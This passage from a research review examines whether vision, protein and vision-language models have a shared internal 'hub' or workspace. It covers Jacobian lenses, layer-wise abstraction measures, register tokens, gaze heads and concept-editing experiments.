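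The main test used DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from pictures without labels or captions. The researchers froze each network and trained simple readouts on it for three tasks:

| Network | Naming objects (accuracy) | Marking regions (overlap, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
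| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2, smaller version | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, the original | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recovered 96% of the original's accuracy at naming objects, and three recovered 98%. Results were weaker on the other two tasks, where even four blocks did worse than the smaller DINOv2. Repetition seems to preserve the identity of an object better than the detail of a scene.

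If one block can process the states at several depths, those states must share a common format, at least within a phase, as a hub requires. The result is also relevant to the complaint by Butlin and colleagues that information in a transformer only moves forward, because a block that runs repeatedly receives its own earlier output as input.

But Raptor's looping does not prove that DINOv2 itself loops. When Jacobs and colleagues trained each block only to predict the next layer's state from the correct previous one, the assembled Raptor scored 3.9%. It worked only after further training taught it to cope with its own errors. It did better when each block also received the number of the layer it was imitating, which lets the block act differently on each pass. Their layer-swapping experiment is more direct evidence about DINOv2. Swapping layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but swapping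 them between phases made the network collapse. However, small Raptors could reconstruct the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones, so part of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

Two of the other findings resemble signs of a workspace. By the last phase, the changes from one layer to the next occupied only about six dimensions. This measures how much changes at each step, and a state can hold far more than one layer changes, so the finding doesn't establish a bottleneck. States for pictures of the same class also drifted into the same region and returned to it after a small push. That is a little like ignition, but the researchers did not use ambiguous pictures to look for a sudden jump. The study therefore supports a common format, but it doesn't test whether unusually many components read from a few directions, and it doesn't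 address specialised modules or selection.

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) describes a network with just one block, which runs at every step from the start of training. Because the same attention heads and neurons recur throughout, researchers can follow what each of them reads as the computation proceeds. They would also need to avoid counting the same neuron more than once when measuring breadth, since a neuron that reads a direction at twelve steps is still one reader. A lens might behave oddly in such a network. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the J-lens to transformers that reuse their layers, notes that a failure of the lens can reveal something about the architecture. A blank reading would therefore not show that the network had no hub.

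### Tokens that gather global information

Another candidate for a hub came from a fault in vision transformers. Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some patches end up with vectors far longer than the rest. These patches tend to lie in areas such as plain background, where neighbouring patches contain the same information. The researchers trained a classifier on a single vector from each picture, either a long one or a normal one. The classifier was much more accurate with the long vectors, so they must hold information about the whole picture. They also held less information about their own patch than normal vectors did.

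Darcet and colleagues suggest that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They therefore gave the networks a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. With registers, the networks no longer needed to overwrite patches.

A register is a position whose vector might contain anything, whereas the J-space is a set of directions that can be active at any position. Registers still have several properties of a hub. There are only a few of them, they hold information about the whole picture, and attention allows every patch to retrieve it. But the evidence doesn't show that several different computations do retrieve it. The classifier experiment shows only that an outside observer can read the information from the registers.

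Registers may instead act as "attention sinks". *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts that researchers gave this name to long-vector tokens in language models because other tokens direct so much attention to them. A head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to fetch, and a sink may serve that purpose. Heavy attention to a register therefore doesn't show that anything reads its content. Jacobs and colleagues found that the registers in DINOv2 settled earliest and changed least from layer to layer, which fits either a stable store for other tokens to consult or a token that does very little.

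Inserting the global content from one picture into the processing of another would help to decide between these possibilities. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* identifies the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activity, which gives much the same effect as registers without retraining. With that degree of control, one could insert the content and see whether the predictions of the object's name, outline and distance all change. If only the name changed, the registers would be serving classification.

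It is also unclear how general the phenomenon is. Darcet and colleagues linked it to large models but could not fully determine which aspects of training cause it, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) later re-examined their claims across architectures. Anyone building a lens for a vision transformer would benefit from averaging over registers, the class token and ordinary patches separately, because a few very long vectors could otherwise dominate the result.

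### Image generators, chess networks and protein models

No hub tests seem to have been published for image generators without text input, game-playing networks or protein models. For image generators, the nearest work is *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026), which studies networks that produce a picture by removing noise step by step. In the paper's images of the features in each block, the shape of a dog's head became clear around the fifth block of an ordinary network and around the third block of a network with an added constraint on its Jacobian. These images indicate where the overall layout of a picture becomes visible, but not how many later computations use it.

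Chess networks may be the most promising place to look for a shared hub. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a version of Leela with 15 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers at each square. BT4 plays at grandmaster level in a single pass, without searching through possible moves, so all its calculation has to happen inside the network. A threat detected halfway through the network might matter for attack, defence and the predicted result, and a shared format should help in such cases. The only study to apply the J-lens to chess reasoning, *The Weight of Silence* (2026), used a model that outputs ordinary vocabulary tokens, so it doesn't show whether a model without words has a shared hub.

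A lens built on a model's outputs is poorly suited to protein models. These models usually learn by predicting hidden amino acids, of which there are about twenty standard kinds, so the lens would have about twenty directions. None of these would correspond to a property such as binding iron, and the effect of that property on the prediction of any one amino acid would vary from place to place and tend to average out. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a protein's raw sequence, the J-lens did show the name of the protein's function, but Claude had learned such names from text. In a model trained only on sequences, a search for a shared hub would have to start from features of the model's internal states and count how many later computations use each one.

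## Comparing where abstract content sits in text, image and protein models

Several researchers have studied at what depth image and protein models hold their most abstract content, which is easier than testing them for a hub, something these researchers did not do. Abstract content here means what an input is about, such as the kind of object in a photograph or the meaning of a sentence, rather than its exact pixels or words. Language models hold it mostly in their middle layers, which overlap with the layers where Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space. Finding the same pattern in models of other data would be a reason to look for a hub at a similar depth. If only some of those models had the pattern, the differences between them might show what produces it.

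### Three measures

Information imbalance measures how well one set of representations predicts another. Take $N$ items, each with one vector in a space $X$ and another in a space $Y$. For each item $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j$ in $X$. Then list all the other items by their distance from $i$ in $Y$, and let $r_i$ be the place of $j$ in that list. The information imbalance is

$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

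If neighbours in $X$ are also neighbours in $Y$, the value is near 0. If the two spaces are unrelated, $j$ is on average halfway down the list and the value is near 1. The value from $X$ to $Y$ can differ from the value from $Y$ to $X$. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the parabola $y=x^2$. Knowing $x$ gives you $y$, but knowing $y$ leaves two possible values of $x$. For example, $x=2$ and $x=-2$ are far apart, but both give $y=4$.

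To measure abstraction, researchers fill the two spaces with paired inputs that share a meaning and little else, such as two photographs of the same kind of thing. Suppose a layer places the first photograph of a black widow closest to the first photograph of a tarantula. The second photographs of each should also be close together if the layer groups pictures by what they show, but they might not be if it groups them by background colour.

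Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers locate any spot on it. A layer's vectors may likewise have thousands of coordinates and vary in only ten or so independent ways. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. When there are many dimensions, most of the space around a point lies far out, so the second neighbour tends to be barely farther away than the first. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

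$$d\approx\frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\left(r_{i2}/r_{i1}\right)} .$$

An average logarithm of 0.5, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 65% farther away than the first, gives a dimension of 2. An average of 0.1, or about 10% farther, gives a dimension of 10.

Entropy measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Stack the vectors for the tokens of one input as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $p_k$ be each eigenvalue of $ZZ^{\top}$ divided by the sum of them all. The entropy is

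$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k .$$

Four directions with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, and the representation counts as highly compressed.

Intrinsic dimension and entropy describe the shape of a cloud of points. Neither is defined in terms of meaning, so a researcher needs other evidence to connect that shape with abstract content.

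### Protein and pixel models

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo et al., 2023) is an early comparison of this kind between two families of transformer. ESM-2 learns from protein sequences by predicting hidden amino acids. Image GPT (iGPT) shrinks a picture, reduces it to 512 colours and learns to predict each pixel, row by row, from those before it. It is therefore autoregressive, like a language model that predicts the next token.

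In the largest ESM-2 model the researchers tested, with 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the network, dropped to between 5 and 7 for a long plateau, and rose again near the output. To locate the abstract content, the researchers used remote homology, the relationship between proteins that share an ancestor and a structure but have very different sequences. At every layer, they measured what share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours were remote relatives. The share was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 at the last layer. People who search for related proteins commonly use the last layer, but the researchers found that using a plateau layer would improve such searches by about 6%.

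The largest iGPT model also reached a dimension of about 32 early on, then dipped to about 22 between 30% and 40% of the way through its layers. Around that dip, 35% of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours had the same ImageNet label, against about 0.3% by chance. The smallest model peaked at 15%, at roughly the same depth. Training produced both profiles, with the early rise in dimension appearing before the compressed middle layers.

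Neither model was trained on text, so a network doesn't need language in its training data to have its most abstract content in its middle layers.

### Autoregressive models and encoders

Acevedo and colleagues then measured text and images on the same scale. For text, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences from novels, each an English sentence and its translation into one of six other languages. The information imbalance was lowest in a group of central layers for every language. When they shuffled the pairs so that the sentences no longer matched, the imbalance was 1 at every layer. English and Italian predicted each other equally well around the middle of the network, but in the last quarter English predicted Italian better than Italian predicted English, which suggests that the central layers depend least on which language the text is in.

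The image comparison used 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with each pair showing two examples of the same class. It compared a large iGPT with DINOv2, an encoder that learns by matching the output of a "teacher" network given a different version of the same image, so it doesn't have to produce a picture.

| Model and layer | Information imbalance | Average rank of the matching neighbour, out of 999 |
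|---|---|---|
| iGPT, 42% of the way through | 0.65 | about 325 |
| iGPT, last layer | 0.85 | about 425 |
| DINOv2, near the last layer | 0.35 | about 175 |
| Unrelated representations | 1.00 | about 500 |

The ranks follow from the formula with $N=1000$. They show that iGPT's peak is weak, since even its best layer does much worse than DINOv2's last layer. But the profiles clearly differ in shape, because DINOv2's imbalance fell all the way to the last layer while iGPT's rose again after the middle.

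Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found the same split among five image models. They trained simple classifiers on each layer to name the object in a picture. In four models, accuracy kept improving up to the final layers. These were a supervised vision transformer, DINOv2, and two models that learn by filling in hidden patches, BEiT and MAE. The fifth model, AIM, predicts the next patch of a picture from the earlier ones. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where its entropy also dipped, much as in the language model Pythia. Skean and colleagues concluded that the training task, not the type of data, drives the pattern.

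Mahaut and Baroni (2026), two of Acevedo's co-authors, later compared iGPT with human judgement in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. For each of 50 photographs, they checked whether people had given it the same names as its nearest neighbours in a model. Agreement rose with depth in DINOv2 and two image classifiers. In iGPT it was highest in the middle layers, but low even there. For a photograph of a sporting dog, the last layers of the other models returned only dogs, often of the same breed, while iGPT's returned pictures with no clear connection.

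| Model | Data | Training task | Most abstract layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | Next token | Middle |
| iGPT | Pixels | Next pixel | About 40% of the way through, weakly |
| AIM | Image patches | Next patch | Middle |
| ESM-2 | Proteins | Hidden amino acids | Long plateau, with a drop at the end |
| BEiT, MAE | Image patches | Hidden patches | Last |
| DINOv2 | Photographs | Match a teacher network | Last |
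| Supervised ViT | Labelled photographs | Name the class | Last |

The type of data is a poor predictor of where abstract content sits, because image models appear in both groups. The training task is a better predictor, but separating autoregressive models from the rest doesn't quite work. ESM-2 fills in gaps using context from both sides, and its abstract content still declines before the output. So does that of BERT, a text model that learns by filling in hidden words. Skean and colleagues scored every layer of several text models on 32 tasks, such as grouping and classifying texts. In nearly every case, an intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and this held for BERT as well as the autoregressive models.

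### Why the last layers may become concrete again

A likelier explanation is that a model whose output has the same format as its input must turn abstract content back into something concrete. Valeriani and colleagues compare their transformers to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. The information that a picture shows a dog helps iGPT predict the next pixel, but the colours of the surrounding pixels help more, so that information is less useful in its last layers. DINOv2 does not predict pixels, so it does not need to turn abstract content back into pixel values.

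Language models show some evidence of this return to the concrete. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to detect from a layer's state whether a sentence contained a particular word. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply after the first few layers and tended to recover in later ones, probably because the model was preparing to output specific words. Vision encoders can lose detail without recovering it. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that pictures rebuilt from the encoder SigLIP 2 were less faithful when they were rebuilt from deeper layers.

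BEiT and MAE both fill in missing parts of a picture, yet they do best at the end. MAE is probably not a counterexample, because it rebuilds the pixels with a separate decoder that researchers normally discard after training. The last layer of its encoder is therefore somewhere in the middle of the network that learned the task, and a profile that included the decoder might fall at the end as iGPT's does. BEiT has no such decoder, but it predicts codes that summarise a patch instead of the patch's pixels, so its last layers may not have to become as concrete.

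The explanation fits Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) less well. This vision encoder was trained to match images and videos with text and never has to reconstruct a picture, yet its best general-purpose representations are in intermediate layers. Perhaps the last layers of any network specialise in whatever its training rewards, and returning to the input format is one common case. DINOv2's last layers would then hold broadly useful representations because its training happens to reward them.

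*Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) describes a model that could help separate these explanations. Like AIM, it goes through a picture patch by patch, but it predicts a vector for the next patch rather than the patch's pixels. If its abstract content peaked in the middle, that would favour autoregression as the cause, while a peak at the end would favour the output format. The test would be imperfect because the model computes these vectors directly from the patches, so they may stay close to the pixels.

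### Disagreements between the measures

Valeriani and colleagues proposed finding the most abstract layers without labels by looking for the dip in intrinsic dimension after its first peak. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite in five language models of about 7 billion parameters each, where classifiers for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy, or close to it, at the peak. The peak shrank when the researchers shuffled the words and was missing in untrained models, so it reflects something the models had learned about language.

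Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Valeriani's team averaged all the token vectors and compared nearest neighbours, whereas Cheng's team used only the last token and trained classifiers. Either way, knowing a layer's dimension isn't enough to locate abstract content, at least in language models.

Cheng's classifiers also stayed about as accurate in the later layers as at the peak, so information about grammar and meaning was still available near the output, even though neighbour-based measures get worse there. A measure like information imbalance depends on the largest differences between inputs. If the last layers add a lot of detail about particular words, that detail can dominate the distances while the abstract content remains intact. The middle-layer peak may show where abstract content is most prominent, and later layers could still use it.

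The entropy dip has a more mundane cause. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace it to the first token of the text, whose vector grows enormously in the middle layers. If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, it accounts for

$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2+99}\approx 99.99\%$$

of the total squared length. One direction then dominates and the entropy is close to zero, whatever the other 99 vectors contain. In Llama-3-8B, entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits. When the researchers removed the feedforward layer's contribution that makes the first token's vector so long, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

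So a dip in entropy is poor evidence that a model has squeezed its content through a bottleneck. This weakens one part of Skean and colleagues' case, because they treated AIM's dip as a sign of the same filtering they saw in text models. Their accuracy results don't depend on the dip. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a layer's states did best between 25% and 75% of the way through language models, while next-word prediction kept improving to the end. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar profile in the DNA model Evo, whose most useful layer for other tasks came just before the compression fully set in.

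### What the profiles leave open

The models in these comparisons differ in more than their training task. In iGPT, each position receives information only from earlier pixels, whereas every patch in DINOv2 can draw on the whole picture. Acevedo and colleagues averaged the states at all positions, so iGPT's average includes states from the top of the picture, which can't reflect anything below them. The version of iGPT they used is also larger, with about 1.4 billion parameters compared with 300 million for DINOv2. Size alone can't explain why the larger model does worse, but it could affect the shape of the profile.

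A fair test would train the same transformer on the same pictures several times, changing only the task. None of these studies did that. The agreement between iGPT and AIM helps because AIM works on patches, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training task from that of the direction of attention.

Even with perfect controls, a middle-layer peak would be weak evidence for a hub, because it would show neither broadcast nor selection. The closest result to broadcast comes from a text model. Acevedo and colleagues found that between about 60% and 90% of the way through DeepSeek-V3, the state of the last token predicted the states of tokens well before it, which it did not do in the first layers. The same information had evidently spread to many positions, but the researchers did not edit any states to test whether different computations use it.

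There is also no reason to expect a hub exactly where the abstraction measures peak, because they cover the whole vector and the J-space accounts for only a small part of it. DINOv2's abstract content is clearest at the last layer, and no later layers exist to use it. Any hub that serves DINOv2's own processing would have to be in earlier layers, which look less abstract on these measures.

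## Testing models that combine vision and language

An image encoder lacks the vocabulary that the J-lens needs, but attaching the encoder to a language model provides one. Most attempts to find a workspace in a model that processes images have used such combinations.

The simplest tests give a language model something other than prose. In addition to the protein sequence whose function appeared in the J-lens readout, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an image of a face, and the readout showed that the model recognised it. Claude's concepts come largely from text, so these results show that a verbal hub can take in other kinds of data once the model has translated them. A model trained only on faces or proteins might still have no hub.

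A language model can use pictures even if its own weights never adapt to them. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system that connects a frozen vision encoder with 417 million parameters to a frozen language model, GLM-5.2, with 743 billion. Training changed only the 50-million-parameter adapter between them. With a Jacobian lens, the patches that showed a dog read as "dog" from layer 12 of the language model, and the patches of grass as "grass". The adapter had learned to put pictures into a form that the existing language model could use.

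### A lens for each half of the model

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, carried out the most thorough study of this kind. In the models they tested, a vision encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model, which they call the decoder, processes them. They fitted one lens to the decoder and another to the encoder. For the encoder lens, they traced the effect of each patch's vector through the rest of the encoder, the connector and the whole decoder. Both lenses produce words from the decoder's vocabulary, so they could compare how easily a word such as "bicycle" can be read at every depth of the combined model.

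The J-lens needed two changes to work on pictures. The original gives every position in the input equal weight. Suppose a picture takes up 900 positions, the question and answer 75, and formatting 25. Image positions would then supply 90% of the average, although the text carries the instructions. Huang and Wang average within each of the three groups and then across them, so each group counts for a third. If $C_c$ is the set of positions in group $c$, the lens for decoder layer $\ell$ is

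$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\left[\frac13\sum_{c}\frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{p\in C_c}\;\sum_{\substack{q\ge p\\ q\in\text{text}}}\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right].$$

The final positions $q$ include only text, because these models output nothing at image positions.

The other change, reference centring, corrects for a large component shared by the states for nearly all pictures. This component makes an ordinary lens return words like "photo" and "image" whatever the picture shows. Huang and Wang average the states for a set of ordinary photographs and subtract this average before applying the lens. They tested the effect on 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object, using a late decoder layer of the model Qwen3-VL-8B and the average state over all image positions. The object's name was among the top ten words for 0.8% of the pictures without centring and 69.5% with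 it. But when they read each image position separately and kept every word's highest score, centring lowered the success rate from 6.3% to 1.6%.

With centring and without a question, object names became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable in the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the decoder and easier again in its later layers. The encoder lens also worked on individual patches. In one picture of a desk, it labelled a potted plant "cup" at one layer and "plant" seven layers later.

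### How the question changes what is readable

Unlike an image encoder, a vision-language model takes a question along with the picture, so researchers can test whether it selects some contents over others. Huang and Wang chose three objects in each of 100 photographs and wrote a question for each object that identified it by its colour, position or surroundings without naming it. They then read the decoder's state just before the answer. A layer passed for a photograph only if the requested object's name ranked above the other two names for all three questions. A readout that did not depend on the question would rank the same object highest each time, so it would score zero.

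In Qwen3-VL-8B, the score was close to zero in the early decoder layers and rose sharply in later ones. It rose much less when the researchers kept the questions but replaced each photograph with plain grey, so the rise came mostly from the picture, not from hints in the wording. Given a picture of a cup and a book, the model answered "cup" both when asked directly about the cup and when told to ignore the book and name the other object. However, "book" was less readable when the model was told to ignore the book.

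This is good evidence that a question controls which visual concepts are most readable. It is weaker evidence that these concepts compete for limited space, because the test compares the ranks of three names and doesn't measure how many concepts the state can hold.

### Replacing the country behind a flag

To find out whether the model uses these concepts, Huang and Wang showed it pictures of national flags and asked questions such as what the country's capital is. To answer, the model has to identify the country from its flag and then recall the capital. When they swapped the single directions for "Canada" and "Australia", as in the Anthropic experiments, the model still answered "Ottawa".

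The researchers suspected that a concept taken from a picture is spread over more words than a concept taken from text, since no word in the input anchors it. They therefore selected a set of directions for each country by a greedy search. The search adds one word at a time and picks whichever best accounts for what remains of the difference between the state for that country and the average for others. Let $P$ be the projection onto the directions selected for both countries, $h^s$ the state for the Canadian flag and $h^t$ the state for the Australian flag. The edited state is

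$$h' = (I-P)\,h^s + P\,h^t .$$

With 25 directions per country, the edit changed the answer to "Canberra". Across the flag pairs, editing five greedily chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals. Editing the roughly eight directions for the broadest set of names for the country, including other spellings, related forms and translations, redirected fewer than half.

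The same country directions also changed the answers to different questions. On 51 pairs of flags, the researchers asked for the country's name, its capital, its continent and four kinds of code, such as its currency code. The larger greedy sets redirected most answers, but were least reliable for telephone codes. For example, when the researchers replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital became Tunis and the currency code became TND, and four of six such answers changed correctly. This extends the France-and-China experiment on Claude to a concept that came from a picture.

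The edits could work simply by copying in part of the answer. The replacement comes from a run in which the model sees the Australian flag and answers the same question, so by the late layers that run's state already favours "Canberra". Huang and Wang excluded the answer's own tokens from the greedy sets, but a related direction could still carry part of the answer, and the main experiments edited every decoder layer. Edits to only a few consecutive layers had little effect in early layers and more in later ones, which would happen whether or not the edits copied in part of the answer. Taking the replacement from a run with a different question, such as one about the flag's colours, would be a cleaner test.

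The researchers also tested whether the model needs these directions. They replaced the country's components with those from a run on a grey image and checked whether the answer became wrong. They then did the reverse, putting the country's components into the grey-image run and checking whether it gave the right answer. With 35 country directions, the reverse edit restored the capital in about 85% of cases, but only 15% of cases passed both tests. The content along these directions can therefore support the answer, but the model usually has another way to produce it.

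### Nine models and a training run

Huang and Wang repeated the main tests on three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. The Qwen models ranged from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In all nine models, the answer became readable and the question began to control the ranking in the middle or later decoder layers. The greedy sets also redirected more answers across the seven flag questions than sets of country names did in every model. Object names were harder to read in two DeepSeek models. Their readability stayed low throughout the middle-sized model and fell sharply in the last few layers of the largest. Within each family, larger models depended less often on the selected country directions.

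The reported agreement on a workspace band deserves somewhat less weight because Huang and Wang set the boundaries of each band by hand. For Gemma, the geometry of the lens directions changed little with depth, so they set the boundaries largely from the readout and selection curves, which they then describe as rising within the band. They acknowledge that these curves cannot independently confirm the boundaries. The curves show that access to concepts changes with depth, but not that nine models have a workspace in corresponding places.

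To see how this access develops, the researchers connected a frozen CLIP encoder to the frozen language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained the connector and a few added embeddings for 12,000 steps on captioned pictures. They then scored how well the image states distinguished each of 32 kinds of object from the rest (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), using directions that belong to the object's name or to related words. The scores started near chance and rose during training, while a comparison of whole image and text vectors stayed near chance. This suggests that the improvement was concentrated in a small part of the state, so comparing whole vectors did not reveal it.

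Huang and Wang also showed the model a cup on the left and a book on the right at several points in training, and asked about each side. Early in training, both names became more readable, but "book" ranked above "cup" whichever side the question concerned. The results for the two questions differed more clearly after 1,000 steps, and at the later checkpoints the correct object ranked higher for each question. Huang and Wang conclude that concepts become readable before the model can reliably access the relevant one.

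The evidence for that order comes from one picture. The decoder's weights never changed, so the run also cannot show a selection mechanism forming inside the language model. More likely, Gemma could already select among concepts in text, and the connector gradually learned to convert pictures into a form to which Gemma could apply this ability.

### Why the encoder lens cannot establish a wordless hub

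The encoder lens picks up recognisable objects before the picture reaches the language model, which might look like evidence of a hub in a vision network. The chain rule shows why it isn't. Leaving out positions and averaging, and assuming a single connector, the Jacobian behind the encoder lens is a product of three matrices:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h^{\text{encoder}}_\ell}=D\,C\,E_\ell .$$

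$E_\ell$ describes the effect of the state on the encoder's output, $C$ the effect of that output on the decoder's input, and $D$ the effect of the decoder's input on its final state. If the encoder's output has one coordinate for an object's identity and another for its distance, and the connector passes on only identity, then $C=(1\;\;0)$. The lens then returns zero for distance, even if every later encoder layer uses distance. But a concept that only the decoder uses can produce a clear word.

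The encoder lens shows what an encoder state can contribute to the decoder's words, but not how many computations inside the encoder share that state. The interventions don't measure this either, because Huang and Wang edited only decoder states. A test for a hub inside the encoder would have to edit the encoder's states and use readouts that don't pass through the decoder.

Huang and Wang claim less than their subtitle, *Selective Access and Global Workspace in Vision-Language Models*, might suggest. They write that they have not identified how selected information is broadcast to different downstream processes, and they regard this broadcast as a central property of a workspace.

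### Would a model that draws have a visual workspace?

All these models output text. People also act with their bodies, and can hold intended movements and spatial layouts in mind. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a hub's format follows a model's outputs. They predict from this idea and the comparison with people that language models that can generate images could develop a visual component to their workspace.

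Nobody seems to have published a test of this in a model that generates both text and images. One obstacle is deciding what the lens should use in place of words. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes models in which a tokeniser converts a picture into discrete symbols, and one network learns to predict both those symbols and words. The image symbols are a natural choice, since each can have its own lens vector. The final positions in the formula above would have to include image positions again, because these models produce output there. Such a lens would still have trouble with a concept like "dog", which makes different image symbols likely in different pictures.

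To confirm the prediction, researchers would have to show that image directions in the middle layers are active even when the model only has to think about a picture, because a model that is about to draw must represent what it will draw. Suppose they show a model an irregular blot that no short phrase describes, then ask whether it would fit through a certain hole, whether it resembles a second blot, and for a drawing of it upside down. The prediction would gain support if replacing one internal representation of the blot changed both verbal answers and the drawing to match, while equally large changes in other directions did not. Researchers would also need a comparison model that received the same training pictures as input but was not trained to produce them. If both models had the same shared visual representation, the ability to draw could not be the reason for it. It would count against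 the prediction if the drawing model's visual directions became active only just before it drew, or served only drawing.

*Artificial Phantasia* (2025) could supply tasks. It introduces dozens of new items for a mental-imagery test in which a person follows three to five instructions to combine imagined letters and shapes, then names the result. For example, a capital D lying on its flat side on top of a J looks like an umbrella. The researchers gave the task to language models in words, though psychologists have traditionally argued that language alone isn't enough for it. A researcher could look for a visual format at the steps between the instructions and the answer, since a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model had used one.

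The design of some image generators makes a single hub less likely. *VoT* (2026) describes a model that keeps separate hidden states for text, visual tokens and the final image, with separate weights in each branch. Its designers froze the branch that handles understanding while adding the new ones, so learning to generate images could not have given that branch a visual component. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* describes using directions taken from text-only language models to change the object drawn by SDXL, a widely used image generator. Those edits act on SDXL's text encoders, so they affect how it represents the prompt and don't show whether it has a visual hub.

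Robot-control models would allow a more demanding test, because the same intention requires different movements in different places. "Pick up the cup" may mean reaching left at one table and right at another. If a model has a shared hub, replacing its internal representation of the intended object should make the arm reach for the new object, wherever it is, and also change the model's spoken account of what it is doing. If only the account changed, that would suggest the model uses the representation to describe the action but not to guide it.

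### Heads that control where the model looks

Researchers have made more progress on how a vision-language model gets information out of a picture. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for attention heads that follow whichever part of a picture the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. If $A_{k,j}$ is the attention that a head pays to panel $j$ when the question concerns panel $k$, the head's gaze score is

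$$\frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}.$$

A head that puts 60% of its attention on whichever panel the question concerns scores 0.6, while a head that always puts 60% on panel 3 scores 0.1.

Researchers took the 100 highest-scoring attention heads out of 1,152 and forced them to attend to a panel the researchers chose. The model's answer then described that panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Doing the same to other heads gave 14.6%, and doing it to all heads made the output nonsensical. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, the model kept numbering its panels "1, 2, 3" while describing the panels they had chosen. On ordinary photographs, steering the high-scoring heads towards an object made the model name it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

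Peak accuracy was between about 60% and 83% in the models whose vision encoder was trained together with the language model, and below 40% in three models with frozen encoders. The clearest contrast is between Ovis and Bunny, which started from the same encoder. Accuracy reached 68.7% in Ovis, where the encoder was trained further, and 8.3% in Bunny, where it was frozen. The models also differ in other ways, so Gandikota and Bau treat the role of joint training as a hypothesis.

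Gurnee and colleagues speculate that gaze heads may play a role like that of the broadcast heads in Claude. A follow-up suggests a narrower job. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, gave the same Qwen model rows of panels that each contained a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside, say, the star. They then copied parts of the model's activity from a run with a different picture and question, to see which part of the answer changed. Four groups of heads turned out to do different steps:

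| Heads | Layers, out of 36 | Job | Effect of copying their activity from the other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | 15–21 | Match the requested shape to a panel | Answer came from the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases |
| 16 relay heads | Mostly 19–23 | Carry the panel's location to where the answer begins | The same, in 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads | 19–34 | Fetch what is in that panel | The same, in 74.0% |
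| 16 language heads | 19–35 | Set the language of the answer | Language changed in 95.3% |

The last row comes from a version of the task with coloured shapes and questions in four languages. This is a clear case of specialised parts, though they belong to a language model.

The location passed between these heads is unlike the contents of a hub, which should reach many different components. When the researchers inserted a different location but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model still gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases. The location therefore affects the answer almost entirely through the gaze heads.

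The gaze heads' output is a better candidate for a hub. Gandikota and colleagues copied this output into one run from another that had a different picture and a question in another language. The model named the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases and never switched language. When decoded into vocabulary words, the heads' output always favoured English or Chinese, whatever the language of the question. So visual content seems to arrive as a concept in a format close to the model's main languages, much as the semantic hub account predicts for this kind of model. The experiment does not test whether several tasks use that concept.

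### What a list of words can miss

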